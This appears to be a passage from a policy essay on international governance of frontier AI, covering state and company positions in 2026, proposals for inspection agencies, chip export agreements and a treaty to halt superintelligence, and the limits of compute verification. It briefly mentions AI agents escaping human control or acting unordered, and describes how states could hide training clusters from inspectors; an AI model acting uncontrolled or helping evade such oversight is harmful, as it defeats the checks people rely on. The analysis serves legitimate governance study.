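| Protection from accidents and misuse | Every state with frontier developers | Set tests, share warnings and coordinate responses |
| Protection from another state's dominance | The strongest states and those they could threaten | Limit the strongest states and check that they comply |
| A share of the benefits | Countries with AI resources and countries without them | Provide compute, training or money and decide who gets it |

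Rival states' interests overlap most on preventing accidents and misuse. Neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, so they can share warnings even if they agree on little else. Such cooperation would not have helped Britain in June 2026, when the US government deliberately cut off British access to Fable 5. Rules to protect Britain from such a cutoff would have to restrain the United States, and the United States would have to agree to them.

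Sharing the benefits of AI does not require limits on frontier models. A fund could pay for data centres in poor countries while the leading companies developed AI as fast as they liked. It would need a budget and a fair way to choose between applicants, but its staff would not need to know how to stop an AI agent that had escaped human control.

Keohane distinguishes control regimes, in which members limit one another's behaviour, from insurance regimes, in which members accept that they cannot control events and share the losses instead. Members of the International Energy Agency, for example, agreed in the 1970s to share oil in an emergency. Under another insurance scheme, the European Community compensated African, Caribbean and Pacific countries when their earnings from exports such as cocoa and coffee fell sharply.

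Countries that depend on foreign AI could set up something similar, with a pool of spare computing capacity for any member that lost access to a model. But insurance works best when a disaster hits only some members. The June order cut off every foreign country at once, so all the members would have needed the pool on the same day. Sharing losses would make little sense for a disaster that harmed everyone equally, such as a worldwide loss of control over AI.

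The political scientist Robert Jervis suggested an exception to Keohane's argument. Rivals might insure one another even against a disaster that hit them all, so that none came out much stronger than the others. Keohane doubted that the states left stronger would pay.

### Why the strongest state may want rules least

The countries most eager to join an agreement are often those that expect to gain more than they contribute. Keohane compares this to life insurance, which appeals most to people at high risk of a heart attack. When countries share research, weak states have much to gain and little to give, but the arrangement will fail if strong states stay out. A country that leads in AI would have to contribute the most expertise to a common regime and give up the most freedom, even though its own experts and companies already provide some of what the regime would offer.

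The leader also has the most say over the rules, because the others need its participation. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that much of international politics is about this kind of influence over the terms of agreements. He studied global communications, including broadcasting, radio frequencies and satellite observation, where states disagreed about which of several mutually beneficial deals to choose.

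The two invented countries Arvia, which has the best AI model, and Belmar, which uses a weaker one widely, can illustrate the point. Suppose they value three possible outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Value to Arvia | Value to Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| No common rules | 4 | 1 |
| An international agency tests all models | 6 | 6 |
| Arvia tests all models | 8 | 3 |

Both countries prefer either kind of testing to no rules, but switching from one kind to the other helps one country and hurts the other. Both kinds lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Better information would not settle the dispute, because each side already knows what it wants.

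Suppose Arvia's lead grows until it gets 7 without any rules. It will refuse the international agency but still accept rules that it controls. If it gets 9 without rules, it will refuse both. Belmar would accept either in all these cases, so the steadiest demand for rules comes from the country with less power to create them.

In Krasner's cases, states formed no regime for radio broadcasting or satellite observation, where power was unequal and they disagreed on basic principles. They did form one to allocate radio frequencies, because two countries that transmit on the same frequency disrupt each other's signals, and no state, however powerful, could solve that problem alone.

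AI raises both kinds of problem. The United States can cut off foreign users by itself, so it has little reason to share that decision, but it cannot stop a Chinese company's agents from attacking American computers without help. Krasner's findings suggest that it will resist rules on access but discuss rules on dangerous agents. Its conduct in 2026 fits that pattern.

But a leading state does not always refuse international rules. After 1945, the United States was far stronger than its allies and still helped build the international rules for trade and money. A leading state that expects rivals to catch up may also prefer to settle the rules early, while it has the most influence over them. A large lead can therefore reduce a state's demand for rules while making it better able to establish them.

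### What each side asked for in 2026

The table below draws mainly on public statements from 2026. Such statements are better evidence of what governments and companies want others to hear than of what they would accept in a negotiation.

| Actor | What it holds | What it asks for | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most leading models and chip designs | Talks with China on dangerous incidents, and secure supply chains among chosen partners | "Globalist regulation" |
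| China | Many strong developers and most refined rare earths | A central role for the UN and human control of AI | A slowdown led by American companies |
| European Union | ASML and a large market | Access to American models and less dependence on them | Models that a foreign government can switch off, in France's case |
| Middle powers | Skilled people, markets and parts of the supply chain | International frameworks (Canada) or broad access (India) | Leaving the rules to the great powers |
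| Developing countries | Most of the votes in the UN General Assembly | Training, infrastructure and access | Discrimination in the AI market |
| Anthropic | Some of the best models and the expertise behind them | Independent evaluators, a slower pace and talks with China | A full pause, or an end to chip controls |

Trump stated the American position at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, as quoted in News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). "SI" stands for superintelligence, his administration's preferred term for AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but admitted it had "some bad elements" that people would have to manage carefully. He had earlier warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its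 race with China.

His administration still wanted some international arrangements. Four days before the speech, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The signatories agreed to cooperate on protecting sensitive technology, infrastructure and supply chains. Keohane counts similar clubs, such as the group of suppliers that tried in the 1970s to limit the spread of nuclear material and knowledge, as regimes.

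Bessent said in an interview reported by the US broadcaster VOA that Trump and Xi had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from their talks included the agreement. The United States thus seems more willing to accept commitments when it can choose its partners or leave the commitments unwritten.

Xi's public position was close to the opposite of Trump's. He said in the summer that AI should be "always under human control" and called for more laws, monitoring and emergency systems. When asked on 28 September about China's new dialogue with the United States, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed it and also supported a central UN role in what he called "a fairer and more equitable global AI governance system".

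Beijing was much less friendly to calls for a slowdown. It dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from global governance. China can consistently want international rules and reject this proposal, because a slowdown would keep it behind the United States. But China gives up little by supporting the UN. Offering to let foreign inspectors into its AI companies would be much better evidence of demand in Keohane's sense.

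Canadian prime minister Mark Carney told the APEC meeting that the lack of global AI governance was an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" for international frameworks, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. India asked for broad access to American models in June and signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, so it may hope to secure access by working closely with the supplier. Middle powers had such ambitions well before 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *The Dawn of Pivotal Powers in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) ranked India 10th and Saudi Arabia 14th in overall AI capacity, and predicted that such countries would use their places in the supply chain to influence the rules.

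The clearest statement of developing countries' demands is a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity, which the UN General Assembly adopted in July 2024 with more than 140 co-sponsors. It called for help to close the technology gap and for a "non-discriminatory business environment". Most of these demands concern the benefits of AI, so a treaty limited to frontier safety would probably leave many of them unmet.

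### What the companies and their staff want

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones and to verify that they complied. The steps need not happen strictly in that order.

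Amodei wants time to study current models because he thinks they are now capable enough to reveal what can go wrong with stronger ones. He considers earlier calls for a pause premature because the models of 2023 could not act or deceive well enough for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them. In November, he still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He proposed laws on risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators, the general pace of progress and the speed at which AI may improve its own successors.

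Other industry leaders supported Amodei, though mostly in general terms. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators, but Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right". Amodei also linked his goal to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees, so the call did not come only from executives. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned against a "handover" of society to AI and asked researchers to change course. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and went much further, calling for a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

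Amodei's terms for China are the weakest part of his plan as a basis for global agreement. He wants to coordinate with Beijing while keeping export controls on chips. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. China would have to accept limits without getting the chips it would most obviously want in return. Anthropic has separately argued that democracies must lead in AI and can shape the rules that govern it. Krasner described this kind of dispute, in which both sides may want rules but disagree about who should benefit most from them.

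Western critics noticed the problem too. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticised an essay Amodei wrote in June for presenting cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that excludes autocracies. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. He suggested emphasising what both sides could lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did in nuclear arms talks.

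Amodei could reply that a slowdown is possible only while democracies have a comfortable lead, and the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this view. But Beijing may speed up in response to an argument that persuades Washington to slow down.

### Whether the companies want rules that suit them

Critics accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the industry instead of the public. Amodei acknowledges the accusation in his September essay. Rules can protect large companies because some compliance costs are the same for every company. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half for one that earns $100 million. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but a newcomer would face the full cost as it approached the frontier.

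Limits on the pace of progress could also preserve the current ranking, because the leader stays ahead if every company improves at the same permitted rate. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He means this as reassurance, but a competitor in Shanghai or Paris could reasonably object to it. In ordinary markets, an agreement between rivals to improve their products more slowly could look like a cartel.

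The companies also need to impress investors. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft paperwork for a possible public share sale, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to expand. A warning that a product is powerful enough to endanger the world can work as an advertisement, though a promise to develop it more slowly could put investors off.

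Some of Amodei's proposals would substantially constrain his own company, Anthropic. A speed limit on AI that builds its successors, for example, would affect the most advanced developers first. Anthropic also committed to using outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei says it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also admits to a conflict, because he believes a leading company can best persuade others to be careful, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

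A rule can be good, and the danger it addresses real, even when a company stands to benefit from it. But the company's word alone is weak evidence, especially for governments that cannot examine a frontier model themselves. If Anthropic supported a law that let evaluators such as METR publish their evidence without the company's permission, outsiders would learn more about its motives than they can from a voluntary scheme.

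## Proposals to limit and inspect advanced AI

An international rule on advanced AI has to specify whom it binds, what it limits, who checks compliance, and what happens to violators. Four proposed designs differ widely on these points.

| Design | Whom it binds | What it limits | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | Member states and their frontier developers | Large training runs that fail common safety standards | National regulators and the agency's auditors | Regulators halt the run, and the country may lose access to chips |
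| Chip agreement | States that make AI chips or the machines behind them | Exports of the best chips to countries that reject the standards | A chip registry, audits and, later, features built into chips | No more chips until the country complies |
| Certification of regulators | Countries that want to trade in products made with AI | Trade with countries whose regulators fall short | An international body that examines regulators | Import bans and possibly export bans |
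| Treaty to halt superintelligence | Every country, if possible | Training above fixed limits, and research towards superintelligence | Inspectors, intelligence agencies and a technical body | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |

### An inspection agency and a chip agreement

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets nuclear safeguards, inspects facilities and helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency with the same three tasks. It would not try to prevent frontier AI. Governments would first require their own companies to give notice of very large training runs, assess the risks, protect the model from theft and share test results. The agency would then turn these national rules into common standards and check that members followed them.

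Auditors would first compare what companies publish with what they promised, then try remote monitoring, and only later visit data centres. The IAEA's inspections also developed slowly, and it agreed its model rules for them only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after it was founded. Belfield thinks the proposed AI agency would probably consist of American allies without China, because of the general rivalry, Chinese objections to chip controls and Western fear of spying. Such an agency could stop allies from undercutting one another's safety rules, but it would leave the race between the United States and China largely unchanged.

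Belfield's second proposal, the Secure Chips Agreement, would help enforce the agency's standards by restricting exports of large quantities of the best AI chips to countries that do not comply. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) similarly restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. The agreement would need few members, since the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the critical stages of production. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start a registry. Countries could not evade the agreement by stockpiling chips, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

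The penalty works only on a country that wants the chips. In 2026 Beijing held back imports of H200s that Washington had already agreed to sell, so it may have less to lose than the proposal assumes. Gulf states have no chip industry of their own and would feel much more pressure. Belfield expects them to resent it, and concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and divide the world by which countries are allowed to have the technology. Critics have long objected to the same kind of division under the NPT.

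### Certifying regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, proposes that an international body certify countries instead of inspecting companies. The body would examine whether each country's regulator enforces a common minimum standard. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains use AI from an uncertified country, and they could also refuse to sell that country chips. The proposal is partly modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Foreign banks then treat those countries with caution.

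A country that depends on exports would lose far more from an import ban than it could earn by hosting a few careless AI companies. But the ban would be hard to enforce, because a customs officer cannot tell from a shipment of shirts whether a forbidden model planned the factory's production. If AI becomes as common as electricity, members would have to block nearly all trade with the country, rely on exporters' declarations, or limit the ban to products such as software and cloud services.

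Belfield sees certifying countries and inspecting projects as two ends of a spectrum. His own scheme borrows from both, since a country's access to chips would depend on its regulation. National rules have developed since 2023 but have not converged on one standard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of the twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms and differ in nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI, only the European Union and South Korea combine a property of the model with a numerical trigger. A certifying body would therefore have to decide, for example, whether one country's rule for banks is as good as another's general AI law.

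### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and believe that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already proposed a moratorium that drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The MIRI draft adds numbers and procedures:

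- **Training.** The draft bans runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People can keep using existing models but cannot retrain them with more than 10^23 operations.
- **Chips.** Within 120 days, each country moves every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into data centres that it has declared and that inspectors can reach. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.
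- **Research.** Countries restrict work on better methods for building frontier models, and the larger permitted runs use only methods on an approved list.
- **Decisions.** A council that starts with only the United States and China governs the agreement, and each can veto any decision. In an emergency the head of the technical body can change the limits at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council agrees.

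The halt would last until researchers had a long record of solving the problem of control, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that the United States would give up its lead. They therefore propose reaching the full treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and trust-building measures.

### How many chips a violation takes

Governments would prefer to limit dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. Belfield and the MIRI draft both propose limiting compute instead. Compute is easier to measure, and it requires expensive chips that need buildings and electricity.

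Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of 10^26 operations or more. A company wants to complete a run of that size in 100 days with chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's top speed.

1. The run takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work by one chip.
2. A hundred days contain 8.64 × 10^6 seconds.
3. The company therefore needs 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6), or about 29,000 chips.

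Algorithms also improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continues, the same capability needs far fewer chips:

| Years later | Operations needed | Chips for 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 megawatts |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 | 10 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 3 megawatts |
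| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 1 megawatt |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 360 | 0.4 megawatts |

These sizes matter because size affects what inspectors can find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can detect most facilities with the power of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody hides them. Such a site has large cooling towers on an unusually small building. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment that looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In the example, the forbidden run falls just below the satellite limit after one year. The limit rests on one analysis, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

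A fixed threshold would become both too loose and too strict. After two years, a developer could use a ninth of the forbidden compute to reach the capability that the treaty was meant to prevent. The rule would also catch more and more ordinary frontier models, because companies keep increasing the size of their runs. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest run would be 16 times bigger after two years.

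How a compute threshold should change as algorithms improve depends on the purpose of the rule. Some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, so that its extra duties apply only to the leading models. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a treaty that aims to keep a particular capability out of reach would have to lower its threshold by two thirds every year. Each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under the treaty and give inspectors more buildings to search. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which name a limit. These limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a difference equal to a little over six years of algorithmic progress at the same rate.

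The same arithmetic explains why the MIRI draft restricts research. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a company could hardly break the rule on a cluster it was allowed to keep on its own premises. After two years of threefold annual improvement in algorithms, it could reach the same capability on that cluster in about 200 days. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

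An agreement that counted only the first long training run would also miss ways to gain capability without a large run of one's own. Ansari lists several, including retraining an existing model, distilling a stronger one, and letting a finished model do more computing for each answer.

### Which checks are ready

Inspectors would have to track new chips, find hidden old ones, and make sure nobody misuses the chips they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new chips to remain feasible because so few factories make them. Inspectors are most likely to fail at finding hidden chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. The run in the example needs less than 3 per cent of that number. If a state hides its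 data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Ansari rates how ready 20 methods are. The most relevant ones for a treaty are these:

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Usable now | Slow, and inspectors cannot watch all the time |
| Records of cloud companies | Usable now | They omit chips that companies own and use themselves |
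| Electricity monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | It cannot distinguish AI from other heavy computing |
| Software that recognises AI training | Usable now with honest operators | Nobody has tested it properly against deliberate disguise |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Near-term | A determined state might imitate the signal |
| Counting operations inside the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototype |
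| Proof of how a developer trained a model | Needs research and development | The methods are not yet secure and efficient enough |
| Chips that need several governments' approval for a large run | Speculative | No prototype, and no agreed way to manage the keys |

A server at a known location can use signal delay to check where a chip is. It sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 300 kilometres away. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares checks on exported chips and describes this method as new but not invasive, and visits by inspectors as established but invasive. Signal delay does not reveal what a chip is doing.

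Proof of training is a method for checking a developer's account of how it trained a model. The developer saves copies of the model's parameters at regular intervals, and an inspector reruns randomly chosen stretches of training to check whether each starting copy leads to the next. If the developer has faked 5 per cent of the stretches, an inspector who reruns 60 of them has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one fake. That would be good evidence about a declared run, but it cannot reveal a second run on undeclared chips.

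Waiting for better tools is risky because they could arrive after the activity has become too small to find. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a way to count operations inside chips, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. Even over the shorter total of five and a half years, threefold yearly progress would reduce the 29,000 chips in the example to about 70, though nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

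*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), recommends combining six largely independent layers of verification. One is security features inside chips, and two use separate devices that intercept traffic between chips or measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. These last three need little new technology, so parties to a treaty could use them first. The paper limits its claims to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

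If each of these three layers independently had an even chance of exposing a violation, all three would miss it only one time in eight. In practice, their failures may coincide, because a government could defeat both whistleblowers and interviews by choosing loyal staff or threatening their families. Several layers are still better than one, but a violation could escape all three more often than one time in eight.

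### How much a state can afford to show

Inspection also creates a danger for the state that allows it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but the same information may help its rival attack. An agreement is possible only if the inspected state can safely grant enough access to satisfy its rival.

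One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors needed very wide access to establish that Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons programmes, and the same access could show the United States where to strike. Coe and Vaynman find similar difficulties among the great powers between the world wars and between the superpowers in the Cold War. Their theory explains why a state with no banned weapons might still refuse inspectors.

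AI raises the problem in two forms. An inspector who can tell what a data centre is training may also learn how to build the model, or steal it. A full register of data centres is also a list of targets, and some strategists expect rivals to sabotage one another's AI projects. The MIRI draft does little to reduce these risks. A developer planning a medium-sized training run must show all its code and data under supervision, and the technical body shares information about the run with the United States and China. Scher and colleagues even count it as an advantage that keeping chips in a few known places would make them easier for other countries to disable.

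Baker and colleagues propose a way to reduce what inspectors need to see. Both sides would build and guard a small computing cluster that they trust. Devices in the data centre would send their measurements to the cluster, which would check them against the developer's declaration while keeping the model confidential. If this worked, rivals could get assurance while revealing far fewer secrets. The devices and the methods of analysis still need much work, and the cluster could not hide where the data centre is.

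Commercial secrets, like military ones, can create opposition to inspections. Belfield notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. He suggests that AI inspectors visit only the largest clusters and check a random selection of racks for tampering. This would expose fewer secrets but give a suspicious rival less evidence of compliance.

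### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Most of these designs borrow from nuclear arms control. Both technologies depend on inputs that are hard to make. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and frontier AI requires advanced chips. Belfield points out that chips are easier to control in one respect, the number of manufacturers. Each civilian product that nuclear exporters control because a weapons programme could also use it has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in chip production have between one and three.

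Other differences make AI harder to control than nuclear technology. Hiroshima showed what a nuclear bomb could do, but experts still disagree about whether superintelligence is possible soon or would be dangerous. Governments built and owned the first bombs, whereas the leading AI models belong to private companies with customers and investors to satisfy. AI could also be useful in almost every industry, while nuclear energy has valuable but fairly few civilian uses, so limiting AI to the same degree would mean giving up far more benefits.

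AI models are also much easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Each new bomb needs its own nuclear material, but someone who steals a model file can make any number of copies. Physics limits how far the plutonium needed for a bomb can be reduced, while the compute needed for a given AI capability has been falling every year. Finally, unlike a bomb, an AI agent may take actions that nobody ordered, so a country's own project could endanger it even if no rival attacked.

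That last difference could help diplomacy. A state gains protection by hiding a nuclear weapon from inspectors, but it endangers itself by secretly building an AI it cannot control. This would help only if governments believed it, which the lack of agreement about the danger makes less likely.

Belfield answers two of these objections. Tests of frontier models can produce evidence about particular risks, such as help with biological weapons, so governments need not settle the whole dispute first. And although a finished model is only a file, the largest training runs need buildings, power and chips that inspectors can see. The second answer holds only while training dangerous models requires runs on that scale.

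### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority should own or manage the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The plan failed within a year. Its experts did not trust inspection alone, because a country could use the same plant for peaceful purposes one year and military purposes the next. If the authority alone could run such plants, finding one run by a country would prove a violation. The MIRI draft similarly presumes that any unauthorised training run above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

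The American financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added that no country should be able to use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with countries first banning the bomb and destroying existing ones. On 30 December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

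The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its advantage before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. A treaty on AI would also have to settle who goes first. China would bear the early risk if it had to admit inspectors before getting access to chips, and the United States would bear it if the chips came first.

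In their study of these years, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe found that radical plans for control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that the support can be tenuous and cynical. Governments may endorse such a plan partly to look reasonable when it fails. They also found that secrecy was important and perhaps harmful. Leaders who cannot discuss a technology openly have trouble judging what a plan for controlling it would do.

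The failure is a single case and does not show that international control is impossible. One side was a dictatorship that had already decided to build the bomb, and historians still disagree about whether either government would have accepted a workable compromise. Later, more modest agreements did better. The NPT now has 191 parties, and START I allowed hundreds of inspections of American and Soviet weapons in its first years. But India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. The world has survived those exceptions, but Scher and colleagues believe that it would not survive a single uncontrolled superintelligence, and if they are right, a treaty on AI would have to be more successful than the NPT.

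### Cheating and dual use

Sceptics expect countries to sign a treaty and cheat. Supporters reply that inspectors need not catch every violation, only enough to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose a state would gain G from an undetected violation and lose L if others caught it. It should comply if the chance of detection is greater than

G ÷ (G + L)

If a state would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 20 if caught, a one-in-three chance of being caught is enough to deter it. If the state expects superintelligence to bring it dominance worth 1,000, and the loss is still 20, that chance must be above 98 per cent. Verification can therefore deter minor cheating much more easily than a serious bid for world power. A state that considers superintelligence uncontrollable would see little gain in building it, so changing beliefs about the danger may improve compliance as much as adding inspectors.

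Dafoe counts dual use among the obstacles to arms control. It is a problem here because the same training run can make a model more useful to both defenders and attackers. The proposals avoid this problem by regulating how developers build models rather than every use of them. The MIRI draft also allows exemptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. Such exemptions work for specialised systems, but they cannot separate the good uses of the next general model from the bad ones, so a halt would prevent both.

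### What a halt would cost

A 20-year halt could have an enormous economic cost. In Sytsma's simulations, reaching an economy of capable AI agents a year earlier is worth about 60 per cent of annual GDP, if the agents are safe. The halt would also delay medicines and other discoveries, and some people who might have lived would die.

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would forgo real benefits, but reply that people could keep using existing models and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is far above the risk governments tolerate from nuclear power stations. They think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but still be too short. However, the case for a halt depends on how much safer each extra year would make the world, which nobody has reliably estimated. If most useful safety research requires experiments on more advanced models, as Amodei's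 argument against an early pause implies, the later years of a halt might achieve little.

Some critics would rather build better defences, or have AI do the safety research during a short pause. Scher and colleagues doubt both. Attackers may gain from AI before defenders have repaired their systems, and some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be much cheaper to use than to stop. An AI that can solve the control problem may be too dangerous to trust. These are reasons not to rely on either alternative, but they do not show that either would achieve less than a treaty that has no political support.

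Belfield's agency would restrict AI development much less, because companies could continue to train frontier models that met its standards. It would also prevent less harm, because a company could release a model with the agency's approval if the tests failed to reveal a dangerous ability.

### Enforcement against a great power

Sanctions can hurt a small country, and a chip embargo could keep it from building frontier AI for years, but the United States or China could withstand much more. The MIRI draft does more than Baruch's plan did to make the agreement acceptable to both, because each keeps a veto. The veto also prevents the council from deciding against either of them, so if one broke the treaty, the other would have to respond on its own authority.

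If a government expelled the inspectors, other countries might have very little time to respond. A country with a million H100 chips in declared data centres could in theory perform 10^26 operations in about three days. Coordinating so many chips would be difficult, and a more ambitious run would take longer, but the government could still move faster than diplomats usually do. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem. If countries destroyed their AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would also lose the use of existing AI. The draft leaves the chips in place and relies on strong verification and the will to enforce it.

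Supporters can answer that a treaty between great powers does not need a higher authority to enforce it. American and Soviet leaders kept several arms agreements because each side knew the other could resume building weapons. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, the threat to resume a race can also sustain caution, provided that each side notices cheating and the cheater cannot win before the other responds. The three-day figure suggests that when chip stocks are large, a cheater could easily win before the other side responds. Governments could give inspectors an earlier and clearer warning by keeping some chips switched off under seal.

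### A watchman with too much power

An authority strong enough to stop dangerous AI might itself become dangerous. It would have records of where the chips are, what developers train and which researchers have the necessary skills. Governments could use these records to track dissidents or hold back competitors. If the authority could also switch off chips remotely, whoever controlled it could threaten the economy of any country that depended on AI. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones, because many states would refuse to give anyone such leverage.

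Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. They expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, which could leave one to ten people in control of it. Their proposed agreement would at least delay superintelligence and give societies time to create safeguards. This comparison is fair only if superintelligence is near and would obey its owners. If AI turns out to be a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, the agreement would create surveillance powers to prevent a concentration of power that would not have happened anyway.

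Several safeguards could reduce the risk. Baker and colleagues recommend monitoring only very large computing projects, protecting confidential data, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips themselves. Other engineers have suggested chips that need licences from all or most of a group of governments. Requiring every member to agree before the authority can switch off a country's chips prevents one bad government from abusing the power, but it also lets a guilty member block action against itself. A majority rule removes that veto, but allows the authority to act against a member that is merely unpopular.

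An authority that can only forbid is also less dangerous than one that builds advanced AI itself. The MIRI draft gives its technical body no superintelligence to command, and either the United States or China can veto what it does. This arrangement protects those two countries from each other but offers others little protection when the two agree, because other countries may join the council's discussions only by invitation and have no vote unless the council admits them. The draft mainly offers those countries security and access to permitted AI infrastructure in return for giving up the chance to build anything more powerful.

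## Proposals to build advanced AI jointly or share its benefits

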